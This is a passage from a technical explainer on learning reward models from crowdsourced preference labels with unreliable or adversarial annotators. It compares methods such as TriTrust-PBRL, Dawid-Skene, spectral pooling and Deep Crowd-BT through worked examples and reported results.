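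The researchers drew reliabilities in these simulations evenly from −1 to 1, so adversarial annotators were as common as reliable ones. Without gold pairs, any method should then reverse the ranking in about half the runs. The reliability methods still scored well on average, possibly because the evaluation corrected the direction of each ranking afterwards, which a developer without known answers couldn't do.

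### Signed trust with a neural reward

BoRaEM's linear system produces one reward per item, so like the original Crowd-BT, it can't score new items. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies gap scaling to neural networks. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, trains simulated robots from comparisons of the robots' behaviour. Each annotator has a reliability value, called trust, and gradient descent adjusts the reward network and the trust values together.

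For each label, maximizing the log-likelihood changes the annotator's trust in proportion to the reward gap times the prediction error. An annotator who keeps agreeing with the learned rewards gains trust, and one who keeps contradicting them ends up with negative trust. If an annotator answers at random, their trust moves towards zero on average. These updates depend on the network's current rewards, so if the network has learned reversed rewards, the wrong annotators will gain trust.

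Hosseini and colleagues made several changes to keep this joint training stable:

1. They pass each trust value through a function that limits it to between −1 and 1, then divide by the largest absolute value in the crowd. This fixes the scale, and everyone starts with a trust of 1.
2. They compute two losses. One updates the network with the trust values frozen, and the other updates the trust values with the reward gaps frozen.
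3. In the network's loss, they multiply each label by a further weight proportional to the size of its annotator's trust.
4. They set the network's last layer to zero, so every reward gap is zero at the start.

The extra weight in the network's loss reduces spammers' influence sooner, while their trust is still falling. But gap scaling already weights a label on a close query in proportion to trust, so the extra weight makes the label's influence proportional to the square of trust. An annotator with half the trust of the best one then has a quarter of the best one's influence instead of half. This does no harm when every annotator is fully reliable, random or fully adversarial, as in most of the study's tests. In a crowd with many moderately reliable people, it would discard useful information.

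When the reward gaps start at zero and all annotators are trusted equally, the first update is an ordinary Bradley-Terry step. Every label counts the same, so the majority of labels determines the sign of the learned rewards. If the network instead starts with large random gaps, the first trust updates favour annotators who happen to agree with those gaps, and training can lock in a reversed reward even when most annotators are reliable. Even with zero starting gaps, one adversarial annotator who supplies most of the labels could still reverse the rewards.

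### Learning reliability when no two people share a query

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the choice probabilities determine the rewards and trust values up to a shift in the rewards and a common scale that may be negative. First, comparisons must link all the items. Second, shared queries with unequal rewards must link all annotators whose trust isn't zero, directly or through other annotators. Fixing the largest absolute trust value at 1 then leaves only the shift and the overall sign undetermined.

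Annotators need to judge some of the same queries because their labels depend only on the product of reliability and reward gap. If one person chooses A over B 73% of the time, the gap may be 1 and their reliability 1, or the gap may be 2 and their reliability 0.5. When a second person judges the same query, the gap is the same for both, so the ratio of their products equals the ratio of their reliabilities.

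The theorem's overlap condition is stricter than necessary, though, because two annotators' reliabilities can be compared even when they share items but no query. Suppose one annotator compares A with B and B with C, and a second compares only A with C. If the first annotator's labels imply a scaled gap of 1 between A and B and another of 1 between B and C, that annotator's scaled gap between A and C would be 2. If the second annotator's labels imply a scaled gap of 1 between A and C, the second annotator is half as reliable as the first.

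Learning a neural reward also doesn't require annotators to label shared items. For example, if the reward is a weighted sum of two features, the learner can use enough labels from one annotator to estimate both weights multiplied by that annotator's reliability. If these products are 2 and 1 for one annotator, 1 and 0.5 for a second, and −2 and −1 for a third, the second is half as reliable as the first and the third is adversarial. The learner can make this comparison without a shared query because the same two weights apply to every annotator.

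The constraint weakens as the network becomes more flexible. If one annotator judges only medical answers and another only programming answers, a large network can fit the two topics almost independently. An unreliable medical annotator then looks the same as a reliable one who was given closer queries. Assigning queries to annotators at random helps, because everyone then judges a similar mix. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover disjoint labelling, and they describe the shared network as a training aid without a guarantee.

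### Tests with simulated experts

All of TriTrust-PBRL's experiments use simulated experts with disjoint labelling. In the first set, there was no robot to train, only 500 artificial trajectories with known rewards. Each expert labelled 256 pairs. The researchers counted a run as correct if the learned rewards had a correlation above 0.5 with the true ones. Over 200 runs for each crowd, the results were:

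| Crowd | Correct with zero starting gaps | Correct with large random gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

The 0% is the same failure that reversed Crowd-BT's rankings in mostly adversarial crowds. The random start does better there only because it follows the majority less often. In a larger test with every mixture of ten experts, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, and was near chance when the two were tied. Nonzero starting gaps of up to about 0.5, roughly what an ordinary network would produce, still gave the right direction in at least 92% of runs with a reliable majority.

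The learned trust also reflected how adversarial an expert was. It was strongly negative for an expert who always judged by the reversed reward, less negative for weaker adversaries, and near zero for an expert who used the reversed reward half the time.

This is an easy setting for disjoint labelling. The learner used the same formula as the true reward, with only 16 unknown weights, and all the experts judged similar items. Each expert's 256 labels were enough to estimate the weights up to scale, much as in the two-feature example. Disjoint labelling would be much harder with a large network that scores text.

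The control tasks are closer to real use, because errors in the reward change the robot's behaviour and so the next queries. Hosseini and colleagues added TriTrust-PBRL to PEBBLE, a standard method for learning behaviour from comparisons. They compared it with plain PEBBLE and two methods that protect against individual wrong labels, RIME and MCP. Three of the four experts were reliable and one was adversarial:

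- On Sweep-Into, in which a robot arm pushes an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, against 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero.
- On Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative, RIME, at most 570.
- On Door-Open, TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

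The differences were smaller when a random expert replaced the adversarial one. This fits the earlier calculation that reversing an adversarial annotator's labels helps more than ignoring a spammer's. A fourth task, Walker-Walk, provided a more direct test. With two reliable experts, two random ones and 500 comparisons, the score was 533 when the fifth expert was adversarial and 263 when the fifth was also random. By 3,000 comparisons, having an adversarial fifth expert was no longer an advantage.

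RIME and MCP don't use annotator identities, so they are weak baselines when one person is consistently wrong. A version of TriTrust-PBRL that keeps the reward network but uses the label-flip model is a fairer comparison. On Walker-Walk, with two reliable annotators, two random and one adversarial, this version levelled off at about 850 and later fell to about 700, while the full method held about 950. But without the extra weight on trusted annotators, gap scaling levelled off at only 550, so the training adjustments affected the result more than the choice of model did.

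This comparison can't show which model describes people better, because every simulated expert had a β of 1, 0 or −1. The two models give identical probabilities at these values, so both fit the experts perfectly and differ only in how well they train.

### Reliability that changes with the context

Like Crowd-BT, TriTrust-PBRL gives each person one reliability for everything they judge. *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption. Hosseini and colleagues describe the method as learning a neural reward together with a β that depends on both the annotator and the context, so the same person can be more reliable in some contexts than in others. It learns from a fixed dataset of one-step decisions. In its main setting, β can't be negative, so the method can ignore an adversarial annotator but can't reverse their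 labels.

The ambiguity of scale returns, and is harder to resolve, when expertise varies by context. If annotators only compare options within the same context, such as two replies to one prompt, the labels reveal the product of expertise and reward gap in each context. Doubling everyone's expertise on medical questions and halving all the medical reward gaps leaves every label probability unchanged. We can therefore learn from the labels who is better at medical questions, but not whether everyone judges the topic poorly or the replies are similar in quality.

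Limiting how sharply expertise and rewards can change between contexts reduces this ambiguity, and labels from a trusted source can resolve it. The method of Czempin and colleagues needs a small number of trusted labels to choose which version of the trained model to keep. TriTrust-PBRL instead assumes that most labels come from reliable people.

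## How can several people's labels on one query be pooled before training?

When several annotators have labelled the same query, a developer can first combine their labels into one answer and then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model to the combined answers. Any existing training code will work, because the reward model is trained without information about who voted for what. The tutorial *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) calls the first stage label integration and notes that it takes little compute because it doesn't involve training a network.

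Unlike Crowd-BT, this two-stage approach assumes that each query has one right answer, which all its annotators are trying to report. Each label is then direct evidence about whether the other labels on the same query are correct.

### Majority vote

The simplest rule takes the answer that most annotators gave. Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini (2013), in *Crowd Labeling*, give its accuracy when everyone is right with the same probability α and errs independently. With 2L + 1 labels, the majority is right with probability

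q = Σ C(2L + 1, k) α^(2L+1−k) (1 − α)^k, summed over k = 0, …, L,

where k is the number of wrong labels and C counts the ways to choose who gave them. At α = 0.7, three labels give an accuracy of 0.784 and five give 0.837. At α = 0.9, the figures are 0.972 and 0.991. If α is below one half, voting makes matters worse, and three annotators with an accuracy of 0.4 reach only 0.352 together.

A majority vote discards who cast each vote as well as the margin. Suppose one annotator has an accuracy of 0.9 and two others have 0.6. Their majority vote is right 79% of the time, so the first annotator's labels alone would be more accurate. Muhammadi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the majority did better than the best individual on some categories of task and worse on others.

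### Weighting votes by known accuracy

Now let annotator i be right with a known probability p_i. Assume again that the annotators err independently, and that A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. If A is better, the probability of the observed votes is the product of p_i for everyone who chose A and 1 − p_i for everyone who chose B. If B is better, p_i and 1 − p_i trade places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that A is better, and taking the logarithm turns these odds into a sum:

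log odds for A = Σ w_i over A's voters − Σ w_i over B's voters, where w_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i)).

Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best rule is a weighted vote. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that this rule is known in machine learning as naive Bayes. A spammer gets a weight of 0, and an adversarial annotator gets a negative weight, which reverses their vote.

In the crowd of three, the first annotator has a weight of log 9, or 2.20, and the other two each have a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41. If the first picks A and the other two pick B, the odds for A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so A is right with probability 0.8. It would take six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote the first.

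### Finding accuracies without known answers

Developers rarely know the annotators' accuracies, but they can infer them from how annotators agree with one another. The Dawid-Skene method does this by EM, treating the right answers as hidden variables. It describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each possible answer for each right answer. If everyone sees a query's two items in the same screen positions, the matrix needs only two numbers, the chance of picking left when the left item is better and the chance of picking right when the right item is better. Unlike a single accuracy, these can capture a habit of clicking left.

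The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give each query a starting probability that the left item is better, for instance 1 or 0 according to the majority vote.
2. M-step: estimate how often each annotator picks left when left is better. Add up the probabilities of the queries where they picked left, and divide by the sum for all the queries they labelled. Do the same for right, and estimate how often the left item is better overall.
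3. E-step: recompute each query's probability by Bayes' rule, multiplying the chances of the observed votes under each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

Suppose three annotators each label the same 20 queries. In the table, "RLL" means annotator 1 picked the right-hand option and the other two picked the left-hand one.

| Votes | Number of queries | Majority | Probability that left is better after one round |
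|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 5 | left | 0.98 |
| LLR | 3 | left | 0.90 |
| LRL | 1 | left | 0.78 |
| RLL | 1 | left | 0.37 |
| LRR | 1 | right | 0.39 |
| RLR | 4 | right | 0.10 |
| RRL | 3 | right | 0.04 |
| RRR | 2 | right | 0.01 |

The majority favours left on ten queries and right on ten. Annotator 1 agrees with the majority on nine of each, for an accuracy of 0.9 on both. Annotator 2 agrees on nine of the left queries but only six of the right ones (0.9 and 0.6), and annotator 3 agrees on seven of each (0.7 on both).

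For RLL, the votes have probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063 if left is better and 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108 if right is better. The probability that left is better is 0.063 / 0.171 = 0.37, so annotator 1's vote outweighs the other two. For LRR, annotator 1 again disagrees with the other two, but their votes outweigh annotator 1's. The results differ because annotator 2 tends to pick left, so a left vote from annotator 2 multiplies the odds for left by only 2.25, while a right vote multiplies the odds for right by 6.

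A second round lowers the probability for RLL to 0.25 and brings LRR to 0.50. A third raises LRR to 0.53, which changes its pooled label to left. The pooled labels now all match annotator 1's. Annotator 1 may deserve this trust, but 20 queries are little evidence for overruling the other two whenever they both disagree with annotator 1.

With larger datasets the method does well. Ibrahim and colleagues report error rates for three sets of labels from Mechanical Turk workers, who were classifying single items or judging sentence pairs rather than stating preferences:

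| Method | Document relevance (TREC) | Bird photographs (Bluebird) | Textual entailment (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.85% | 21.29% | 10.31% |
| Dawid-Skene EM | 30.02% | 12.03% | 7.25% |

Researchers have also looked for better starting points for EM than the majority vote. On these data, a version of EM with a more careful start lowered the error by less than half a percentage point.

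### Reading accuracy from the covariances

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) introduces the Spectral Meta-Learner, which finds each annotator's weight from the covariances between annotators' votes, without an iterative search for the right answers.

Write a vote for the left item as +1 and a vote for the right item as −1, and let Y be the right answer in the same code. Let π_i be annotator i's balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy when left is better and their accuracy when right is better. The vote of annotator i can then be split into three parts:

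vote = constant + (2π_i − 1) Y + error.

If errors are independent once Y is known, two people's votes can only vary together because both follow Y. Their covariance is therefore

(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)(1 − b²),

where b is the share of queries on which left is better minus the share on which right is better. Every covariance between two different people is a number for the first person times a number for the second, times a constant. A matrix with this structure has rank one, and its leading eigenvector lists the numbers 2π_i − 1, up to a common factor.

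Suppose three annotators have balanced accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and b is 0. Their values of 2π − 1 are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the three covariances are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Given only the covariances, the learner can multiply the two that involve the first annotator and divide by the third to get 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, the square of 0.8. Since 0.64 is also the square of −0.8, the learner again has to assume that most annotators are better than chance.

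The diagonal of the matrix doesn't fit the pattern, because a person's covariance with themselves includes their own errors. Parisi and colleagues replace it with values inferred from the other entries before computing the eigenvector. Skipping this correction matters little in a large crowd but can badly distort the weights in a small one. In the crowd of three, the uncorrected eigenvector gives weights in the ratio 1 : 0.93 : 0.60 instead of 1 : 0.5 : 0.25, so any two annotators outvote the third, as in a majority vote.

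The final label is the sign of the weighted sum of votes. The weight 2π − 1 is a straight-line approximation to the optimal log-odds weight, accurate when annotators are only slightly better than chance. It gives experts too little weight, since an annotator who is never wrong should have infinite weight but gets only five times the weight of one with an accuracy of 0.6. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be suboptimal when one voter is much better than the rest.

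The tests of the spectral method used computer classifiers rather than people. In simulations with 100 classifiers, 600 questions and balanced accuracies from 0.3 to 0.8, the method was significantly more accurate than a majority vote, and running EM afterwards improved the results little. On 17 real datasets, each with predictions from 33 machine-learning programs, EM did at least as well when it started from the spectral method's results as when it started from a majority vote.

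### Spectral labels in reinforcement learning

Chhan and colleagues applied the Spectral Meta-Learner to reward learning in a method called Crowd-PrefRL. Every member of the crowd labels every query, and the Spectral Meta-Learner combines their labels into one. A neural reward model then trains on the combined labels with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. A robot learns from the reward and produces new behaviour for the crowd to compare.

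All the annotators were simulated. Each had a randomly drawn sensitivity to reward, a slight tendency to judge a clip by its ending, and up to a 20% chance of an accidental mistake. This gave error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The researchers drew 100 crowds of each size: 7, 11 and 15 members. They had each crowd label clips from the Walker-Walk task.

Spectral labels had fewer errors than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to 4 percentage points. Crowd size made little difference. In nearly all crowds, the spectral labels were also more accurate than the best individual member, whom a developer couldn't have identified without known answers.

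To test whether more accurate labels produce better behaviour, Chhan and colleagues trained robots on labels from two crowds of 15. They chose one crowd in which spectral labels were about 4 points more accurate than majority labels, and another in which the two were about equally accurate. With the first crowd, robots trained on spectral labels earned more reward than those trained on majority labels on all three tasks (Walker-Walk, Quadruped-Walk and Cheetah-Run), and came close to robots trained on perfect labels on the first two tasks. With the second crowd, the differences were mostly small.

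The first result probably overstates the gain for a typical crowd, since 4 points is near the top of the range. The researchers also ran each comparison ten times, dropped the two best and two worst runs, and averaged the other six. This limits the influence of outliers, but it also makes the method look more consistent than it is.

Chhan and colleagues describe using the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix and don't mention the diagonal correction. The correction matters less for their crowds than for a crowd of three. If 15 annotators have error rates spread evenly from 15% to 40%, the best annotator should get 3.5 times the weight of the worst, and the uncorrected eigenvector gives about 3 times.

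### Finding a minority in the weights

The same weights can also be used to identify a group with different aims. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 users watching a one-legged hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. The users compared 100 pairs of trajectories from a robot that had trained briefly on both goals. The majority's weights were mostly above zero and the minority's mostly below, so the two groups were easy to separate.

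When the robot had trained four times as long, the separation disappeared. By then it had learned to move fast and jump high at the same time, so a trajectory that was better by one standard was usually better by the other, and the two groups gave mostly the same labels. The weights can therefore be used to identify a minority only if the queries compare trajectories that the two groups would rank differently.

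In a larger crowd, with a majority of 110 and a minority of 40, a standard clustering method determined the number of groups from the weights alone. It found two groups for the briefly trained robot and one for the other. Pooling labels separately within the two groups gave error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority, measured against each group's own goal.

Without this separation, a negative weight reverses the minority's votes. If someone in the minority picks the trajectory with the higher jump, their vote counts as evidence that the other trajectory is better, just as an adversarial annotator's vote would.

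### When annotators make the same mistakes

All the weighting rules above assume independent errors, but many people tend to get the same hard queries wrong. Suppose three annotators are each right 95% of the time on easy queries and 55% on hard ones, and half the queries are hard. Their average accuracy is 0.75, so a learner that assumes independence puts the chance that a unanimous vote is wrong at 3.6%. The true figure is 8.2%, because all three are more likely to be wrong together on a hard query.

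Some models also estimate each query's difficulty. Muhammadi and colleagues describe GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label is the logistic function of the product of the annotator's skill and the query's easiness. This is the gap-scaling model with easiness in place of the size of the reward gap. But GLAD estimates easiness separately for every query, whereas a reward model can use comparisons of A with B and of B with C to infer that A and C are far apart.

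Annotators can also share a wrong criterion, such as always choosing the longer reply. Parisi and colleagues study an extreme case, a cartel whose members all follow a shared target instead of the truth. The covariance matrix then has rank two. If the target is unrelated to the truth, the leading eigenvector corresponds to the group with the larger sum of (2π − 1)², where the cartel's accuracy is measured against its own target. If that is the honest group, the spectral vote gives the cartel no weight given enough queries, while a majority vote still counts its members.

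But a small cartel can dominate the leading eigenvector if its members agree closely enough. Ten honest annotators with an accuracy of 0.7 have a sum of 10 × 0.4² = 1.6. Three people who follow the length rule 95% of the time have a sum of 3 × 0.9² = 2.43. The leading eigenvector would then give the three the most weight, and the spectral labels would mostly record which reply was longer. A majority vote among all thirteen would be much more accurate.

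Ibrahim and colleagues describe a method that groups annotators by the correlations between their answers, pools the labels within each group, and then pools the groups' answers. People who copy one another's mistakes therefore count more like one voter than like many. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this grouping improved both majority vote and Dawid-Skene.

### When most labels are missing

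Crowd-PrefRL needs a label from every user on every query, which Chhan and colleagues name as a limitation. With fifteen users, each query needs fifteen labels, far more than most preference datasets have. If annotators skip queries, the learner can still estimate the covariance between two annotators from the queries both labeled, but the estimate is poor when they share few queries. With 100 shared queries, the standard error is about 0.1, while the true covariance between two annotators who each have an accuracy of 0.6 is only 0.04.

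A closely related method, which infers the answers from the leading eigenvector of a matrix of agreement between queries, also requires complete labels. On the Mechanical Turk data, its error rates were 43% for document relevance, 28% for bird photographs and 49% for textual entailment, all worse than a majority vote. A version adapted to missing labels cut the error on textual entailment to 9% but did no better on the other two tasks, so missing labels only partly explain the method's poor results.

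Dawid-Skene handles skipped queries better, because an annotator who skipped a query adds no factor to the product. It still needs annotators to label some of the same queries. If they label disjoint sets, the majority vote on each query is its only label. The first M-step therefore estimates that every annotator is always right, and the algorithm stops with the original labels.

### What the reward model no longer sees

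Turning a pooled probability into a hard label discards the uncertainty. In the earlier example, A was right with probability 0.8. A hard label treats this as a certain win for A, so training pushes the reward gap up with weight 0.5 when the two scores are equal and continues to push it up however large it gets. If the developer keeps 0.8 as a soft label, the weight at equal scores is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the push stops once the gap reaches log 4, or about 1.39.

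Soft labels distort rewards in a different way, because the probability that A is better is a poor measure of how much better it is. Suppose ten annotators with an accuracy of 0.8 split seven to three for A. Under the optimal vote, the odds for A are 4⁴, or 256 to 1, and fitting a reward model to that probability gives a reward gap of 5.5. Plain Bradley-Terry, which uses the share of votes, gives a gap of log(7/3), or 0.85. If the three dissenters misread the query, A may be far better. If they disagreed because the two items are close, the smaller gap is more accurate, and pooling has removed the evidence that the items are close.

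Pooling also ignores the content of each query's items. If the pooled labels put A above B, B above C and C above A, at least one must be wrong, but the first stage cannot detect the error. The reward model may later contradict one of the labels, but by then the annotators' estimated accuracies are fixed.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that, on several datasets, including images and music labelled by Mechanical Turk workers, methods that learn from the items and individual labels together outperformed methods that pool the labels first. In the EM version, the E-step uses the model's prediction for each item instead of the overall share of each answer. For preference data, that prediction would be the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the current rewards.

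## Can each label be checked against the other labels and the learned reward?

Pooling compares the labels on a query with one another but ignores the items. Crowd-BT compares each label with the learned reward, and the other labels on the query affect that comparison only through the reward. Zhang and Kashima try to use both sources of evidence directly in Deep Crowd-BT, the model mentioned earlier that gives every label its own reliability.

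They designed it for batch reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour without trying anything new. These recordings often lack rewards. A StarCraft match has a final result, for example, but nobody scores the individual actions. Their plan is to have a crowd compare clips from the recordings, fit a reward network to the labels, add the network's rewards to the recordings, and train an agent on the result with a standard algorithm.

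### The case against one reliability per person

Zhang and Kashima give two reasons why a fixed reliability for each annotator is inadequate for their data. One is that several people label each query, so the other answers, and the track records of the people who gave them, are evidence about whether any one label is correct. If a trusted annotator preferred B, someone who preferred A is more likely to be wrong. Crowd-BT does not take this evidence as an input.

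Their other reason is that a limited budget allows only a few annotators per query. They propose smoothing these few noisy labels with the reward network's prediction, which draws on all annotators' labels. They also expect reliability to depend on difficulty, since "equally good" is a less believable answer when one clip is far better than the other.

These two reasons conflict, because when a pair has fewer labels from other annotators, the model relies more on a reward that it is still learning.

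### From the inputs to the loss

For each label, Deep Crowd-BT works as follows:

1. The reward network's average scores for the two clips give the Bradley-Terry probability p that the first clip is better.
2. The model looks up the annotator's embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. This replaces Crowd-BT's single number η.
3. It sorts the co-labels by answer (first clip better, equally good, second clip better) and averages the embeddings of the annotators in each group. An empty group gets a list of zeros.
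4. A second network, the reliability network, takes the annotator's embedding, the three averages and p, and outputs a number α between 0 and 1.

The number α then takes the place of η in Crowd-BT's formula, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first clip is

P = αp + (1 − α)(1 − p).

The loss is the usual cross-entropy between P and the label, with "equally good" counted as half a label for each clip. Bayes' rule gives a label's credibility from α and p, just as it did from η and p in Crowd-BT. A label for one clip still moves the gap by the label's credibility minus the clip's Bradley-Terry probability.

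The loss on an "equally good" label is lowest when P is 0.5. The model can reach that value by giving the clips equal rewards or by setting α to 0.5, which treats the annotator as guessing, so the label is ambiguous between the two.

### One query, three annotators

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 prefer A, annotator 3 prefers B, and the current reward gap is 1 in A's favour. All three annotators have a Crowd-BT reliability of 0.8. Zhang and Kashima publish no values of α, so the ones below are invented to illustrate the behaviour they intend. Each label for A agrees with one other label and with the learned reward, so its α is 0.9. The label for B disagrees with both other labels and the reward, so its α is 0.6.

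| Label | Reliability in Crowd-BT | Credibility in Crowd-BT | Intended α | Resulting credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: A | 0.8 | 0.916 | 0.9 | 0.961 |
| Annotator 2: A | 0.8 | 0.916 | 0.9 | 0.961 |
| Annotator 3: B | 0.8 | 0.595 | 0.6 | 0.356 |

In Crowd-BT, the two labels for A each push the gap up by 0.185 and the label for B pushes it down by 0.327, so they nearly cancel. With the intended values, each label for A pushes the gap up by 0.230 and the label for B pushes it down by only 0.087, so the majority clearly prevails.

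Training probably doesn't produce these values, because the inputs that Zhang and Kashima list for the reliability network don't include the label being assessed. The network receives annotator 3's identity and the fact that both co-labels and the reward favour A, but not annotator 3's choice of B, so it can only predict how faithfully annotator 3 will report.

Minimizing the loss favors values of α that predict the labels well. Suppose that, across the dataset, annotators in this position choose A 70% of the time. The α that predicts this is 0.93, because 0.93 × 0.731 + 0.07 × 0.269 is about 0.70. When annotator 3 then chooses B, the label has a credibility of 0.84, compared with 0.595 in Crowd-BT. The model is meant to make a lone dissenter less credible when the co-labels and the reward agree, but here it makes the dissenter more credible.

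Adding the label to the reliability network's inputs would make matters worse. The loss would then be lowest with α at 1 for every label that agrees with the current reward and at 0 for every label that contradicts it, regardless of the co-labels. Training on each label would widen the existing gap between the two predicted rewards. Consulting the co-labels is a sound idea, but this likelihood does not train the reliability network to use them properly.

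### Training the two networks in turn

If both networks started from random values, α could fall below one half for many annotators and reverse good labels. Zhang and Kashima avoid this with an initial phase in which the reward network trains on the plain Bradley-Terry loss, as if every label were correct, while the reliability network trains to output 0.99 for every label. Because 0.99 is only a placeholder, they block the reliability network's objective from changing the reward network.

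After that, they alternate, following Crowd-BT's procedure. They train the reward network for several gradient steps while the reliability network and the embeddings stay fixed, then train the reliability network and the embeddings while the reward network stays fixed. They keep Crowd-BT's pull towards zero, and they also penalise large network parameters because the networks otherwise overfit.

### Estimating the answers and the annotators together

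An older method, from *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010), uses the same three kinds of evidence without a reliability network. Its aim was to train a program to recognise cancer in medical images. Only a biopsy can confirm whether a growth is malignant, so the training labels often come from several radiologists who disagree. The method treats the correct label for each image as unknown and uses EM to estimate it together with the classifier and each radiologist's accuracy.

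This is the extension of Dawid-Skene mentioned at the end of the previous section. It replaces the overall share of positive cases with the classifier's prediction, and the M-step also retrains the classifier, using the estimated answers as soft labels.

For preferences, the Bradley-Terry model is the classifier, and the log odds that A is better equal the reward gap plus the weighted vote from the previous section. An annotator with a reliability of 0.8 has a weight of log 4, or 1.39.

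In the example, this comes to 1 + 1.39 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 2.39, so A is better with probability 0.916. Each label for A therefore has credibility 0.916, and the label for B has credibility 0.084. These values are consistent because all three labels concern one hidden answer, whereas Crowd-BT draws a separate hidden answer for each label. With a single label per query, the formula is the same as Crowd-BT's.

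Raykar and colleagues tested the method on 2,115 regions of mammograms with known biopsy results, using simulated radiologists. They measured AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random malignant case above a random benign one. With two experts and three novices, the joint method reached 0.913 on the training data, compared with 0.882 for a classifier trained on majority votes and 0.915 for one trained on the biopsy results. With one expert and seven novices, the joint method reached 0.906 and the majority-vote classifier reached 0.884.

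The joint method outperformed a two-stage version that first estimates the answers from the labels alone and then trains the classifier on those estimates. The joint method's classifier had an AUC of 0.905, against 0.884 for the two-stage version. The estimates of the true answers improved more, from 0.921 to 0.972. This is direct evidence that using the items as well as the labels helps to judge which annotators to believe, although the simulated radiologists behaved exactly as the method assumes.

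These image tests included only four real radiologists, who had assessed 75 lesions on breast MRI scans. On lesions held out of training, the joint method scored 0.879, compared with 0.828 for majority voting and 0.909 for training on the biopsy labels. The joint method's estimates of the true answers scored 0.944, barely better than the majority vote's 0.937. All these differences are imprecise because there were so few lesions.

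The method assumes that each radiologist is equally accurate on every image, and that radiologists err independently given the correct answer. Raykar and colleagues concede that neither assumption is quite true, because some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion and nearly all recognise an advanced cancer. Deep Crowd-BT was meant to relax the first assumption.

### Four Atari games

Zhang and Kashima tested Deep Crowd-BT on recordings of an agent learning to play Breakout, Seaquest, Enduro and BeamRider. They sampled 50,000 clips of 30 steps from each game and drew queries from them at random. For each game, 2,500 simulated annotators labelled at most 20 queries each, for a total of up to 50,000 labels. No more than ten annotators labelled any one query.

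Each annotator gave the correct answer with a fixed probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.7, and otherwise picked one of the two wrong answers at random. When one clip is better, on average 70% of labels are correct, 15% are "equally good" and 15% are reversed. Fewer than 1% of annotators do worse than random guessing among the three answers, so almost none are adversarial.

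The two baselines were plain Bradley-Terry and a majority vote followed by Bradley-Terry. All methods used the same reward network. The researchers then trained an agent on each learned reward for 200 rounds of 62,500 gradient steps and recorded its average score in the game. They repeated everything three times, with different clips.

The scores appear only as curves. Deep Crowd-BT's agent finished highest on Seaquest and Enduro. By the end, majority vote came close to it on Breakout, and both majority vote and plain Bradley-Terry came close on BeamRider. Deep Crowd-BT's agents also learned faster on all four games. The result is encouraging for a method that models reliability, since plain Bradley-Terry came close on only one of the four games.

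The evidence on whether reliability should vary from label to label comes from only two games. For these, Zhang and Kashima removed the co-labels from the reliability network's inputs, and then also removed the reward prediction. Without both inputs, α depends only on the annotator, and the model is Crowd-BT with a neural reward.

| Game | Co-labels removed | Co-labels and reward prediction removed (neural Crowd-BT) |
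|---|---|---|
| Breakout | worse than the full model, better than plain Bradley-Terry | slightly better than the full model |
| Seaquest | almost no change | much worse than the full model |

Neural Crowd-BT thus did better on one game and worse on the other. Zhang and Kashima suggest that the simpler model overfits less on Breakout. They conclude that the value of each component depends on the game and that combining the two overcomes the drawbacks of each. Two games with three runs each are too few to establish that, particularly since the combination did worse than the simplest version on one of them. They also didn't test the co-labels without the reward prediction, so the contribution of co-labels alone is unknown.

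The simulated annotators make the comparison harder to interpret. Each has the same accuracy on every query, which is the assumption that Zhang and Kashima criticise in Crowd-BT. Co-labels still help to identify the right answer, but there is no relationship between reliability and difficulty for the network to learn. Simulating annotators who make more errors on close comparisons would have tested their objection more fairly.

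Twenty labels per person are also too few to estimate accuracy precisely. Even if the correct answers were known, an estimate of a typical annotator's accuracy would have a standard error of 0.10, while the true accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.14. Much of the apparent difference between annotators would be due to chance. This favours methods that use information from other labels, and may explain why neural Crowd-BT did badly on Seaquest.

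Simulated labels can mislead in other ways too. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compared the most common kind with crowdsourced human labels on tasks in which a simulated body learns to stand, walk and run. The simulated labels were a good substitute for human ones only in some circumstances. But they didn't have to match the human labels closely to produce similar performance, so unrealistic labels don't automatically invalidate a result like this one.

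### When a wrong reward discredits correct labels

Any method that judges labels by the reward it learned from them risks being circular. Suppose A is better, but the reward network wrongly scores B higher by 2. Three annotators, each with a reliability of 0.8, then label the query, and all choose A.

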